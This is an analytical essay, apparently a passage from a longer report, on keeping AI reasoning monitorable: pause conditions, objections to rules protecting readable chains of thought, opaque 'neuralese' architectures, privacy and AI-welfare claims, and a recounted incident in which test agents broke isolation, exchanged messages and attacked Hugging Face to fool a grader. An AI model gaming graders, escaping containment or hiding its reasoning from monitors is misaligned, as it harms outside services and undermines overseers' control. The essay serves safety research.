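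The other common objection is that the work would move to countries without a pause. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and Trump describes AI as a race that the United States has to win. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause would not depend on either. A foreign rival that is eight months behind and keeps its current pace would catch up after eight months of an American halt, or after 16 months if American companies worked at half speed instead. This supports Amodei's view that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one gives up relatively little strategic advantage. It also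 means a long unilateral halt is risky unless other countries also hold back.

Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a pause with Chinese President Xi Jinping and compares it to Cold War arms talks. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices." Governments could make different choices, but each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

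### When a halt should end

Without an agreed test, a halt could end as soon as it became inconvenient, or continue because nobody wanted responsibility for lifting it. Legislators could reduce both risks by setting the conditions for ending it in advance. For example, they could require monitors to catch a specified share of planted sabotage by current frontier models, and have an outside body run the trials. Passing would permit only a limited increase in capability before the next trials, since monitors that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones.

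Berg's letter allowed work to resume if scientists either understood the hazards better or could reliably contain them. An AI law could likewise let a developer that still can't read its models' reasoning resume work if there is strong evidence that the models can be contained. After the events of September, that evidence should have to come from someone other than the developer.

Researchers might never meet either condition, in which case a halt that supporters had presented as temporary would become permanent. An expiry date would prevent this, but companies could then wait for it to pass and resume without adequate oversight. Congress could require a new vote every year or two to keep the halt in force, so that elected officials would have to decide openly whether the remaining risk still justified it.

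## The case against protecting readable reasoning by rule, and what a rule would cost

A rule to protect readable reasoning would disrupt AI development far less than a halt, but some researchers think it would still be a mistake. The best-known objections came from inside OpenAI during the dispute over Astra. The people who made them want developers to be able to oversee their models, but doubt that protecting the chain of thought is a good way to achieve that.

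### Too brittle to organize around

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that reading the chain of thought was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He admired people's efforts to protect it and thought they had been worthwhile. But he didn't want anyone to make its legibility a principle, and he called strategies that depend on that principle "definitely doomed."

He later added that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was about the worst safety strategy he could imagine. One reason to agree is that companies rarely accept shared limits that cost them money. If they use up their goodwill on protecting the chain of thought, they may have little left for an agreement about whatever replaces it. Pachocki and colleagues found that models become harder to monitor as developers scale them up, which strengthens this argument. If the chain of thought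 will lose most of its value within a year or two under any architecture, companies would give up better designs for very little benefit.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early if it is useful now and nobody has a long-term replacement. Suppose a company that reads the chain of thought catches 80 serious incidents this year that it would otherwise miss, 50 next year and 20 the year after. The method is failing, but a company that abandoned it today would miss 150 incidents over those three years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agreed with Achiam that the method is fragile but thought it would be insane to discard it before there was something better. Neel Nanda defended the chain of thought in reply to people who considered it already useless or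 expected interpretability to make it unnecessary.

Shavit also denied that the method is unsound, arguing that researchers can measure how far to rely on it. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of guilty cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When they trained a model to obscure its reasoning, the score fell, as it should.

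Later results give both men some support. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two frontier training runs. However, OpenAI found that Astra, unlike earlier models, gained control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning. So a reassuring result may not hold for later models, but OpenAI noticed the change because it was still measuring.

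Achiam has a good argument against a permanent rule, or against a rule that encourages companies to neglect other methods. It is much weaker against a rule that expires once tests show that reading the chain of thought no longer helps.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon shares Achiam's doubts. He considers the chain of thought a by-product of current training methods and expects it to break eventually, though not yet. In his view, a model already reasons in "neuralese" whenever it computes anything within a single forward pass, and frontier models get significantly better at this every few months. He thinks developers should preserve monitorability by whatever means work, and he expects interpretability to provide them. He stressed that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment staff.

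He is right that every model does some opaque reasoning, but the amount of it determines how much of a long plan the model still has to write down. His argument favors a rule like Hubinger's, which tests the monitor, over one that protects text for its own sake. The two rules would have similar effects until another monitoring method works as well as reading the model's reasoning, because a company that gave up readable text would probably fail Hubinger's test.

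### False confidence

A rule requiring readable reasoning could also lead executives and regulators to mistake a reassuring transcript for proof that a model is safe. OpenAI arguably made a similar mistake with Astra. In Astra's system card, some of the evidence that the model was well aligned came from monitors that read its chain of thought, although the card also reported that this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable.

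Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 sensitive tasks a month without reading their reasoning, and 2% of the tasks go badly wrong. The company misses all 20 failures. If it then adds a monitor that catches 80% of failures, it misses four. But the company may now feel safe enough to assign 5,000 tasks. Then 100 go wrong, and it misses 20 again. If the monitor's catch rate later slips to 50% without anyone noticing, the company misses 50, more than it did with no monitor.

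This argument assumes that companies are more cautious when they can't read their models' reasoning. The Hugging Face attack suggests otherwise. Tomek Korbak has said that OpenAI wasn't monitoring such test runs at the time because it mistakenly thought its sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents worked, was good enough. Anyone who thinks we would be safer if developers couldn't rely on the chain of thought has to explain why developers would slow down without it.

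Still, people who want to protect readable reasoning should take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz, who is one of them, thinks giving up on the chain of thought would be a smaller mistake than relying entirely on it to last.

### Penalizing the careful, and the risk of a sudden jump

Like advocates of an early agreement, Delaney, Guest and Araujo worry in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that competition will push developers to abandon readable designs. A rule that binds only some developers could make this worse by giving the lead to companies that care less about safety, or to countries without the rule.

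Achiam thinks that public reports about how frontier models work help other developers catch up, so such details should be disclosed only if the public interest in them is extraordinary. A rule about architecture would require someone to examine those details. A regulator could keep them confidential, but a leak becomes more likely as more people see them.

Delaney and colleagues favored coordination despite the difficulty, but one of them published doubts alongside the report, in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*. The report had concentrated on new architectures. While the team was finishing it, OpenAI and Apollo Research showed that some chains of thought from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in text, were already hard to decipher. The author wondered whether reinforcement learning alone would make monitoring unworkable. By the end of the project, policies to protect readable reasoning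 seemed less clearly beneficial than they had at the start.

The author also worried that if a rule held for a few years and then collapsed, companies might all move computing power to the newly permitted designs at once, causing a dangerous jump in capabilities. Suppose other improvements make AI development three times as efficient each year, and opaque designs offer a further tenfold gain. Without a rule, companies would probably get that gain gradually. If they got it all in the first month after a ban ended, they would make about two years of ordinary progress in that month, since 3^2.1 ≈ 10.

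The fear that capabilities would jump suddenly after a ban ends is hard to reconcile with the advocates' argument that the first opaque models would probably look harmless. If engineers need several generations to learn how to use a new design, capabilities will rise more gradually. A sudden jump is more likely if companies spend the ban perfecting opaque designs on small models, which a rule about frontier models would allow. But forbidding those experiments would deprive safety researchers of opaque models to study.

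### What a model loses when it writes a word

The more companies could gain from opaque reasoning, the more strongly they would resist a rule, and in principle they could gain a lot. An ordinary model loses information whenever it reduces the vector from its last layer to a single token. Suppose a model solving a maze gives "left" a probability of 40% and "right" 38%. If the software picks "left," that word doesn't show that "right" was almost as likely.

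Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that an ordinary model never stores the top layer's output, though later passes can still draw on vectors from lower layers. Each vector in their own model has 1,536 numbers and, at 16 bits per number, can hold 24,576 bits, nearly 1,500 times as much as a token.

This ratio compares capacities, and the gain in performance could be far smaller because the next step may not need most of what the vector contains. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that discarding information may even help, because errors are easier to correct in discrete words and the lower layers don't have to handle everything left over from the previous pass.

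### Coconut

Researchers have tried passing on the vector itself. At Meta, Shibo Hao and his colleagues modified GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, to reason mostly without words (Quanta Magazine, 2025). They called the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought," in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024).

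The model reads a question normally. A marker then switches it to a latent mode, in which it uses the final layer's output vector from each pass as the input to the next, without choosing a word. After a fixed number of passes, another marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

The researchers taught the model to do this in stages. They first trained it on complete written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors one at a time, starting with the first. With two vectors per step, a three-step solution became two vectors and two written steps, then four vectors and one written step, and finally six vectors and an answer. They trained the vectors only to help the model predict the text that came next, not to encode the missing words.

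The table shows the share of correct answers. GSM8k consists of grade-school math problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles, and ProsQA requires more planning.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer without reasoning | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
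| The stages without any vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

On math, Coconut needed about a third as many steps as written reasoning (8.2 versus 25.0) but scored almost nine points lower. On ProsQA, it scored nearly 20 points higher. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the vectors' ability to hold several options at once. In one puzzle, the model first gave its highest probability, 33%, to one category, but a step later it gave 87% to a category on a different branch. A model reasoning in words would have had to commit to one category at the first step.

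The last row of the table weakens this explanation. A model that went through the same stages but used no vectors scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of the advantage over written reasoning seems to come from the training schedule. The vectors made a large difference only in math, where Coconut still did worse than a model that wrote its reasoning down.

### Recurrent depth

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model that still generates text but loops through some of its layers before producing each token. It has two layers that take in the text, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two more that produce the next token. The core starts from a random vector. On each loop, it combines its current vector with the original input, which keeps the process stable. With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 =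 132 layers.

The team varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would learn to work with many different numbers of them. The first attempt failed because the model's vectors for all the words in a passage became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loops and predicted text as well with one loop as with 32. The third succeeded after the team changed how the model rescales its vectors and made it learn in smaller steps.

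Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved about 10% of the GSM8k problems and the twin about 2%. After 800 billion tokens, the looped model solved up to 42% with 32 loops and none with a single loop, so its performance depended on the loops.

But this doesn't show that looping is efficient, because the looped model did far more computation per token than its twin. Huginn has only 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took roughly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 66% of the same problems after training on 4 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters in billions by training tokens in trillions gives a rough measure of the total computation, which is 32 × 0.8 ≈ 26 for Huginn and 7 × 4 = 28 for OLMo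 2. OLMo 2 did much better with about the same amount of computation, although its training data was also more carefully chosen.

Huginn's gains also leveled off, with about eight loops enough for nearly its best score on an easy commonsense test, though more loops helped on math. It still did better on GSM8k when given worked examples and allowed to write out its reasoning, so the loops had not replaced the chain of thought.

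### Why long opaque reasoning is hard to train

Full recurrence makes training unstable, in addition to forcing it to proceed one token at a time, the obstacle that *AI 2027* emphasized. To learn how an early vector in a long chain should change, the training software traces an error in the answer back through every later step, and each step strengthens or weakens the error signal. Over 100 steps, a signal that weakens by 10% per step shrinks to 0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003 of its original strength, while one that strengthens by 10% per step grows almost 14,000 times. In either case, the model learns little of use about the early vector. Geiping and colleagues avoided much of this problem by tracing errors back through only the last eight loops.

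The lack of examples may be the hardest problem to solve. People have written down a vast amount of their reasoning, but nobody has a comparable collection of good reasoning in vectors. Coconut had to start from written solutions and gradually replace the written steps with vectors. Without that gradual transition, it did slightly worse at math than a model that didn't reason at all. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* predicts that the lack of examples will make language hard to abandon. But it also notes that companies now spend a larger share of their computing power on training after the model has learned to predict text. Losing parallel processing matters less at that stage, so the relative disadvantage of recurrence is shrinking.

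### The best results since

Wang and colleagues avoided much of the sequential bottleneck. At every step, their model picks a word and sends the top vector back to the bottom, combined with that word. During training, the model reads a whole passage normally, shifts each top vector one place to the right, and reads the passage again with those vectors added. Each reading processes all the words at once. Three readings were enough to make the feedback stable over long stretches of text, although the team doesn't know exactly why. The model could also do the first three-quarters of its training in the ordinary way.

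The resulting model, with 1 billion parameters, matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. But the extra readings take computing power. The version that used the most was trained on 400 billion tokens with as much computation as an ordinary model would use on 600 billion, which is also 1.5 times as many. It therefore needed less text but no less computation. It did better after further training to follow instructions, when it beat an ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens in three of four math and coding tests. This suggests that an ordinary model would need about 1.7 times as much computation (1,000 / 600) to match it on those tests.

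The design adds less than 1% to the computation the model needs to write each word, which would appeal to a company with millions of users. It would also appeal to a company running out of good text to train on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the chain of thought harder to monitor. Before instruction training, their model often wrote less reasoning before answering, though this effect weakened after it trained on ordinary written examples. Redwood Research excludes both this design and Coconut from its definition of reasoning rooted in natural language, so a rule that used the definition could cover a model that still writes a chain of thought.

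Looped transformers mainly save storage. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models with an effective depth of 20 layers. The eight-loop version has about 31% as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same width, but it still runs 20 layers for every token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop makes a model slower and normally increases the memory it needs for earlier text. However, Geiping and colleagues limited that memory without lowering Huginn's score on a conversation test.

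*Parcae* (2026) gives a reason to expect more looping as training budgets grow. For models of a fixed size, the best number of loops rose in proportion to training computation to the power of 0.40. Ten times the computation would therefore call for about 2.5 times as many loops, and a thousand times for about 16 times as many. The trend may not hold for frontier models, whose developers can also add parameters. Running extra loops after training brought diminishing returns.

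### How large the monitorability tax is

There is no public evidence that any frontier model has gained much from opaque recurrence. The Information reported that looping improved Astra's performance, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop. Wang and colleagues did the largest training run of any closely related design, and their model was far smaller than frontier models.

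The monitorability tax could therefore be close to zero today and still become large. Delaney and colleagues argue that what kind of coordination is needed depends on how this tax on developers compares with the benefit to society. To see what different gains would mean for a company that kept its models' reasoning readable, suppose again that other improvements make AI development three times as efficient each year.

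| Efficiency gain from an opaque design | Computing power saved | Delay for a company that does without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 4 months |
| 3 times | 67% | 12 months |
| 10 times | 90% | 25 months |

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* expects neuralese to win at a threefold gain. That threshold is a guess, but the table suggests why it's reasonable. A company might keep a promise that left it four months behind, especially since it and its customers use readable reasoning to debug models and catch misuse, but it would have much more trouble keeping one that left it a year behind. The tenfold gain in the author's poll would put it two years behind, which few companies would accept voluntarily. A law could survive a larger gain than a pledge because domestic rivals would be under the same limit, though foreign rivals would not.

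The results from Wang and colleagues are near the top of the table. The 50% to 90% savings that Kahn reports for looped transformers equal twofold to tenfold gains, enough to undermine a ban if companies could reproduce them in frontier models. Those savings should be treated with caution because Huginn performed poorly against OLMo 2, and the size of the saving depends heavily on which models researchers compare.

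A rule would accomplish most if switching to unreadable reasoning brings a moderate gain. With almost no gain, companies would have little reason to switch even without a rule. With a tenfold gain, the rule would probably fail and might set off the jump in capabilities that its critics fear. The published experiments are compatible with a moderate gain, so a temporary rule looks workable for now. Policymakers should decide in advance how to relax it gradually if the gain turns out to be large.

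Developers can also pay for more readable reasoning today without changing their architecture. Guan and colleagues found that a company can often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. Computation is roughly proportional to model size times tokens. If the large model writes 1,000 tokens per task and a model a quarter of its size needs 8,000, the smaller model uses 8,000 / 4 = 2,000 units of computation compared with 1,000 for the large one, so it costs about twice as much to run. A government could require this substitution when it buys AI for sensitive work, without banning any design. It won't help with tasks that only the largest models can do, however long a smaller one reasons.

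## Whether anyone has a claim to private machine reasoning

Some people want to keep a model's reasoning private because a chain of thought can contain a customer's medical history, material that a rival company could train on, or instructions for something dangerous. Some philosophers add that if AI systems ever have interests, constantly reading their thoughts might wrong them.

These claims differ in whom they would keep from reading the reasoning. A patient may want to hide her medical history from a restaurant but not mind if a safety team sees it. A company wants to keep its model's reasoning from competitors but has good reason to read it itself. Only a claim on the AI's own behalf could weigh against letting anyone read it, including the developer.

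### Users and their personal information

An AI agent that runs errands for someone needs access to personal information and has to judge whom to share it with. A doctor may need to know what medication a patient takes, but a travel website doesn't. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgment with 20 fictional people, each with 26 pieces of personal data, in eight situations such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, for a total of 4,160 prompts. The researchers told the models to use placeholders for personal data in their reasoning.

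The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. Even the best, DeepSeek-R1, used a placeholder in only about 5% of its chains of thought. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the chains contained real personal data. Most of these leaks happened because models asked for someone's age tended to write it down while reasoning about whether to share it.

Longer reasoning better protected users' private data from people who saw only the answer, but exposed it more often to anyone who could read the chain of thought. When the researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that kept private data private rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of chains containing private data rose by about 12. Models also sometimes continued their reasoning in the answer by mistake, and outsiders could induce them to reveal their reasoning.

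This is a good reason to keep chains of thought from third parties, but a weaker reason to keep them from the developer, whose systems have usually already processed the same data in the user's prompt. Opaque recurrence wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that reasoned in vectors would still have access to the user's age and could include it in an answer.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes several attempts to keep personal data out of the chain of thought, including training models to reason without it. This could make monitoring worse. A model that learns to leave out a patient's diagnosis might also learn to leave out other things people object to, which is the usual worry about grading the chain of thought. Green and colleagues found that anonymizing agents' reasoning made the agents less useful. A company could avoid both problems by leaving the model's reasoning alone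 and masking personal details in the copy that human reviewers see.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Developers have good evidence that rivals want their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the results. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and Moonshot AI tried to extract its reasoning traces. Google disrupted a campaign against Gemini that had a similar aim and used more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just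 Security.

Publishing raw reasoning would save these companies a lot of effort, but hiding it offers only partial protection. The third company, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, roughly four fifths of the total, and Anthropic says MiniMax was targeting Claude's skill at coding and using tools. A rival can learn much of that skill from what the model does, without seeing its reasoning.

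Anthropic argues that copying endangers the public too, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right. Neither that commercial interest nor public safety justifies hiding a model's reasoning from a government evaluator or an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no model to train.

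The public has a more direct interest in keeping machine reasoning secret when it contains dangerous information. Green and colleagues cite two studies in which open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often wrote harmful content in their chains of thought even when their final answers were safe. If someone asks how to make a poison, a model might work out part of the method before refusing, and a user who could read the chain would still get that part.

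An overseer needs to see this kind of material because it shows that the model has the information needed to make the poison and that only its tendency to refuse protects the public. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind has said it may give outside evaluators raw chains of thought to "bound latent capabilities," meaning to establish the most a model could do, when access is proportionate to a specific purpose.

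### Why unpublished reasoning might be more candid

Pachocki defended hiding o1-preview's chain of thought by arguing that secrecy helps keep it honest. Safety researchers take this argument for secrecy more seriously than any other. In its January brief, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because it wanted developers to be free of outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them.

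For example, a customer asks for a refund, and the model writes in its chain of thought that the customer is probably lying, then sends a polite reply. If the customer can read the chain of thought, they complain. Enough complaints give the company a strong incentive to train the model to write kinder thoughts. That training might make the model less suspicious, or it might only stop the model from writing its suspicions down. In the second case, the company's monitor loses information about what drives the model's behavior, and the company may not realize it.

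This is plausible, though it also suits the Forum's members, who have commercial reasons to keep the chains of thought secret. A company could resist the pressure by refusing to train on the chain, whatever customers said, or by showing them a summary written by another model. But both options depend on the company's self-control, and avoiding the temptation is probably easier.

Auditors could create the same pressure. If an auditor marked a company down for every alarming passage in its AI's reasoning, the company would want that reasoning to look better. Auditors should therefore ask whether the monitors catch misconduct, and treat an alarming passage as a reason to investigate rather than as an offense in itself.

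The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders must trust the developer's reading of its own model. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. That may well be true, but the public can't check it without the full record. In a later report on misconduct by its agents, OpenAI printed excerpts from their reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations," presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Readers can compare each excerpt with its interpretation, but they can't see what the company left out. If it published 20 passages out of 10,000, readers would learn little about the rest, even from perfect translations of the 20.

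METR did its own brief investigation of the Hugging Face agents' reasoning. That kind of access removes most of the need for trust without exposing the reasoning to customers or rivals. The arguments against publishing the reasoning therefore don't justify denying all outsiders access to it.

### A claim on the model's own behalf

*Sentient AI in robots and agents* defines a moral patient as something that people can wrong or benefit for its own sake. Most people think a dog is one and a calculator isn't. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that some AI systems have a realistic chance of being moral patients in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of this.

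If so, some ordinary safety practices look troubling. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined them in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). MINT Research's review *AI Welfare* summarizes their comparisons: confining an AI resembles captivity, deceiving it resembles propaganda, and interpretability raises concerns about privacy. Their argument is conditional, so it doesn't show that current models have any privacy to lose, but it does mean that a company can't assume inspecting a model's reasoning is always harmless.

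Bradley and Saad (2025) develop the point about surveillance through a thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation based on the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mental abilities match or exceed an ordinary adult's, and the science of her time strongly suggests that she is conscious.

OpenMind constantly monitors her behavior and thoughts. It usually doesn't tell her, because it wants to know how she thinks when she believes nobody is watching, so she can't consent. The company might later shape her mind until she would agree to the monitoring, but Bradley and Saad consider such consent worthless if it comes from deception and brainwashing. They conclude that OpenMind probably wrongs her in the way a futuristic totalitarian state would wrong citizens by watching their thoughts.

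OpenMind might justify surveillance as self-defense, since an unaligned Emma could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reject that justification for destroying copies of her, because the company knowingly created the danger. Their objection also has some force against surveillance, although watching someone is a much milder response to a threat than killing her.

Someone who accepts all of this still has little reason to favor opaque models. Surveillance is only one of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe, and a company that stopped reading Emma's thoughts would still be confining her, deceiving her and making her work without pay. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying the creation of such systems until the ethical problems are resolved, and they oppose releasing unaligned ones. In practice, their position is closer to supporting a halt than to letting models think in private.

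Emma is also much more like a person than a language model is. Bradley and Saad chose her partly for this difference, since people don't yet have a commercial incentive to discount an emulation's interests. They think advanced successors of today's models could raise similar challenges, but whether mental privacy is one of them depends on why people are entitled to it.

### Which grounds for mental privacy carry over

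McCarthy-Jones (2019) considers autonomy the best reason for mental privacy in *The Autonomous Mind*. People who know that others can see their thoughts feel pressure to conform and begin to censor themselves, sometimes without noticing. After Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance in 2013, searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by 10%. In an older experiment, researchers gave people electric shocks after they said certain words in a free-association task. The participants used those words less often afterward, even without shocks, and some didn't realize why.

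The shock experiment resembles training that penalizes a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. Reading the chain is different because it doesn't change the model's weights, although a model that has learned people read its reasoning may write differently. So if the argument from autonomy applies to AI at all, it applies most clearly to grading the chain of thought during training. Safety researchers already want companies to avoid this, for the unrelated reason that it makes the chain less informative.

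McCarthy-Jones makes a similar distinction for people, between a right not to reveal one's thoughts and a right not to be penalized for them. American courts generally require a substantial step toward a crime before they punish an intention, but they have disagreed about what counts. In one case, a city banned a convicted sex offender from its parks after he visited one, had criminal thoughts there and left without acting on them. Three judges held that the city was punishing pure thought. The full court reheard the case and upheld the ban, reasoning that the city had responded to his actions.

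A developer can't always wait for a substantial step, since an agent may go from a written plan to a damaging command in seconds. But stopping an agent that has planned a break-in is more like restraining a suspect than punishing one. Retraining the model so that its successors never form such plans is harder to reconcile with autonomy. McCarthy-Jones also recognizes a right against having one's thoughts manipulated, and developers choose a model's values from the start. If models had that right in full, the objection would apply to alignment itself, and keeping the chain of thought private would do little to address it.

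A claim based on dignity depends even more on what kind of thing the model is. McCarthy-Jones borrows the view that a person's thoughts deserve respect because that person has chosen, organized and guided them. He emphasizes people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it fits their values. A reasoning model can write down a plan, criticize it and choose another, which looks similar from outside. But *Sentient AI in robots and agents* warns that a system can represent its own states and limits, and use those representations to control its behavior, without any subjective awareness. So if a model writes that it would prefer privacy, that doesn't show it has anything to protect.

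A chain of thought could count as thought even if it is only text. McCarthy-Jones follows philosophers who count calculating with pen and paper as thinking, and he wants the law to protect diaries and internet searches as thought. On that view, a model's written notes would be as good a candidate for protection as the vectors inside it, provided the model had a mind.

Privacy also supports intimacy, because people show affection and trust by choosing whom to let into their inner lives. This argument seems to apply poorly to AI systems, since no one has shown that current models have such relationships.

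The concern about power applies more easily to AI. McCarthy-Jones objects to brain-reading technology partly because it overwhelms people's natural ability to conceal their thoughts and gives its owner a large advantage over them. An AI company has far more power over a model than any government has over a citizen, since it can read the model's reasoning and copy, edit or delete the model. If models were moral patients, they would need protection from abuse of this power. But people usually guard against such abuse by limiting what the powerful may do and having someone else check that they comply. An outside auditor could do this checking for a model only with access to the model.

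Even people don't have complete mental privacy. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) examines whether authorities could lawfully scan a suspect's brain without consent. European law protects freedom of thought absolutely, but nobody has settled which mental states count as thoughts. The right to private life also covers brain scans, but courts balance it against other interests and have allowed compulsory DNA testing to fight crime, for example. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that some brain-reading without consent could be lawful.

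They also question the arguments for giving mental privacy special status. The law can already make a witness remember an event and describe it truthfully, so they doubt that checking whether the witness has done so takes away much more autonomy. They ask why reading a mind should be worse than tapping a phone or reading a diary. McCarthy-Jones would answer that a diary deserves absolute protection too.

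If Ligthart and colleagues are right, even an AI with a person's full moral status could be subject to some inspection. But the law they describe deals with particular investigations, and it might not permit reading every thought of an innocent person for life. If McCarthy-Jones is right and such an AI had the same absolute right, a developer wouldn't be allowed to read its chain of thought at all. It would then be sensible not to build the AI, because releasing it unmonitored could endanger everyone else.

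### How much weight to give the claim now

Some critics would give the claim almost no weight. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) argues that care should go to living beings first, and that the potential to suffer should not determine who is entitled to it. But someone who thinks AI suffering is possible and important can also support monitoring, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose a company runs 10 million copies of a model and thinks there is a 5% chance that they are moral patients. Suppose also that reading their reasoning for a year would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The monitoring would then save an expected 0.001 × 1 billion = 1 million lives. The expected number of moral patients under inspection is 0.05 × 10 million = 500,000. For the monitoring to do more harm than good, the harm to each moral patient from a year of inspection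 would have to be worse than two human deaths.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to compare an AI's loss of privacy with a human death. Someone who believes in an absolute right to privacy would refuse to compare them. But the example shows why the stakes matter. Monitoring that helps prevent a disaster is easy to justify even if the model might be a moral patient. If the company were reading the same chains to write better advertisements, the benefit would be tiny, and a small chance of wronging millions of minds might outweigh it.

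AI systems might also benefit from monitoring. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports that Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, has argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. If he is right, undetected misconduct threatens other AIs as well as people. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that safety and welfare sometimes conflict, but calls the choice between them a false one because many of the best measures serve both.

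Reading a model's reasoning is probably one of those measures. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* recommends that companies look for indicators of consciousness and other morally significant capacities, and they probably can't do this well without examining what happens inside their models. If a model were in distress, its chain of thought might be one of the few places where anyone could detect it.

Companies can still limit who reads the reasoning and why. An automated monitor could read a million chains of thought and pass only the most suspicious 0.1%, or 1,000, to staff. The company could let staff read them only for safety, debugging and welfare research, and forbid anyone to train on the chains. It could also delete chains after a fixed period unless an investigation needed them. Ligthart and colleagues worry that future analysts could extract much more from a stored brain scan than its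 original purpose required, and analysts could do the same with stored reasoning. Most of these limits would be worth adopting for users' sake alone, so a company doesn't need to decide first whether its model is a moral patient.

Consent is harder to fix. A company could truthfully tell its models that it monitors them, which would remove the deception in Emma's case. But some models might then behave well only because they expected to be monitored, so testers would learn less about how they act when they think they are alone. Telling the models also wouldn't make their consent voluntary, since the company trained the models that give it.

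Opaque recurrence would be a poor way to give a model privacy. The company could still copy, edit or delete the model, and could try to decode its vectors whenever it liked. Outsiders, however, would find it much harder to tell whether the company was mistreating the model.

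## How much readable reasoning reveals, and why it is weakening

A ban on opaque designs is worth its drawbacks only if overseers learn a lot from readable reasoning and the ban would help keep it readable. There is good evidence that they learn a lot. Whether a ban would help depends on why models are getting harder to monitor, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to determine why.

### What readable reasoning has revealed

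The best evidence comes from the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI let outsiders read the reasoning of nearly all the agents that took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist learned in six days at OpenAI from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

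OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, but for some programs this was impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

Most of the agents already had the answers. They wanted to find out how the automated grader worked and fool it, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained the answers. If we had only a record of their actions, we would probably conclude that they were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly interested in the grader, and about 30% in solutions or other agents' attempts. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains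 that the company's version of the grader never checked how an agent got the string, so the attack did not improve their scores.

A developer needs to know this to fix the problem. Hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them. OpenAI is instead training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task seems broken.

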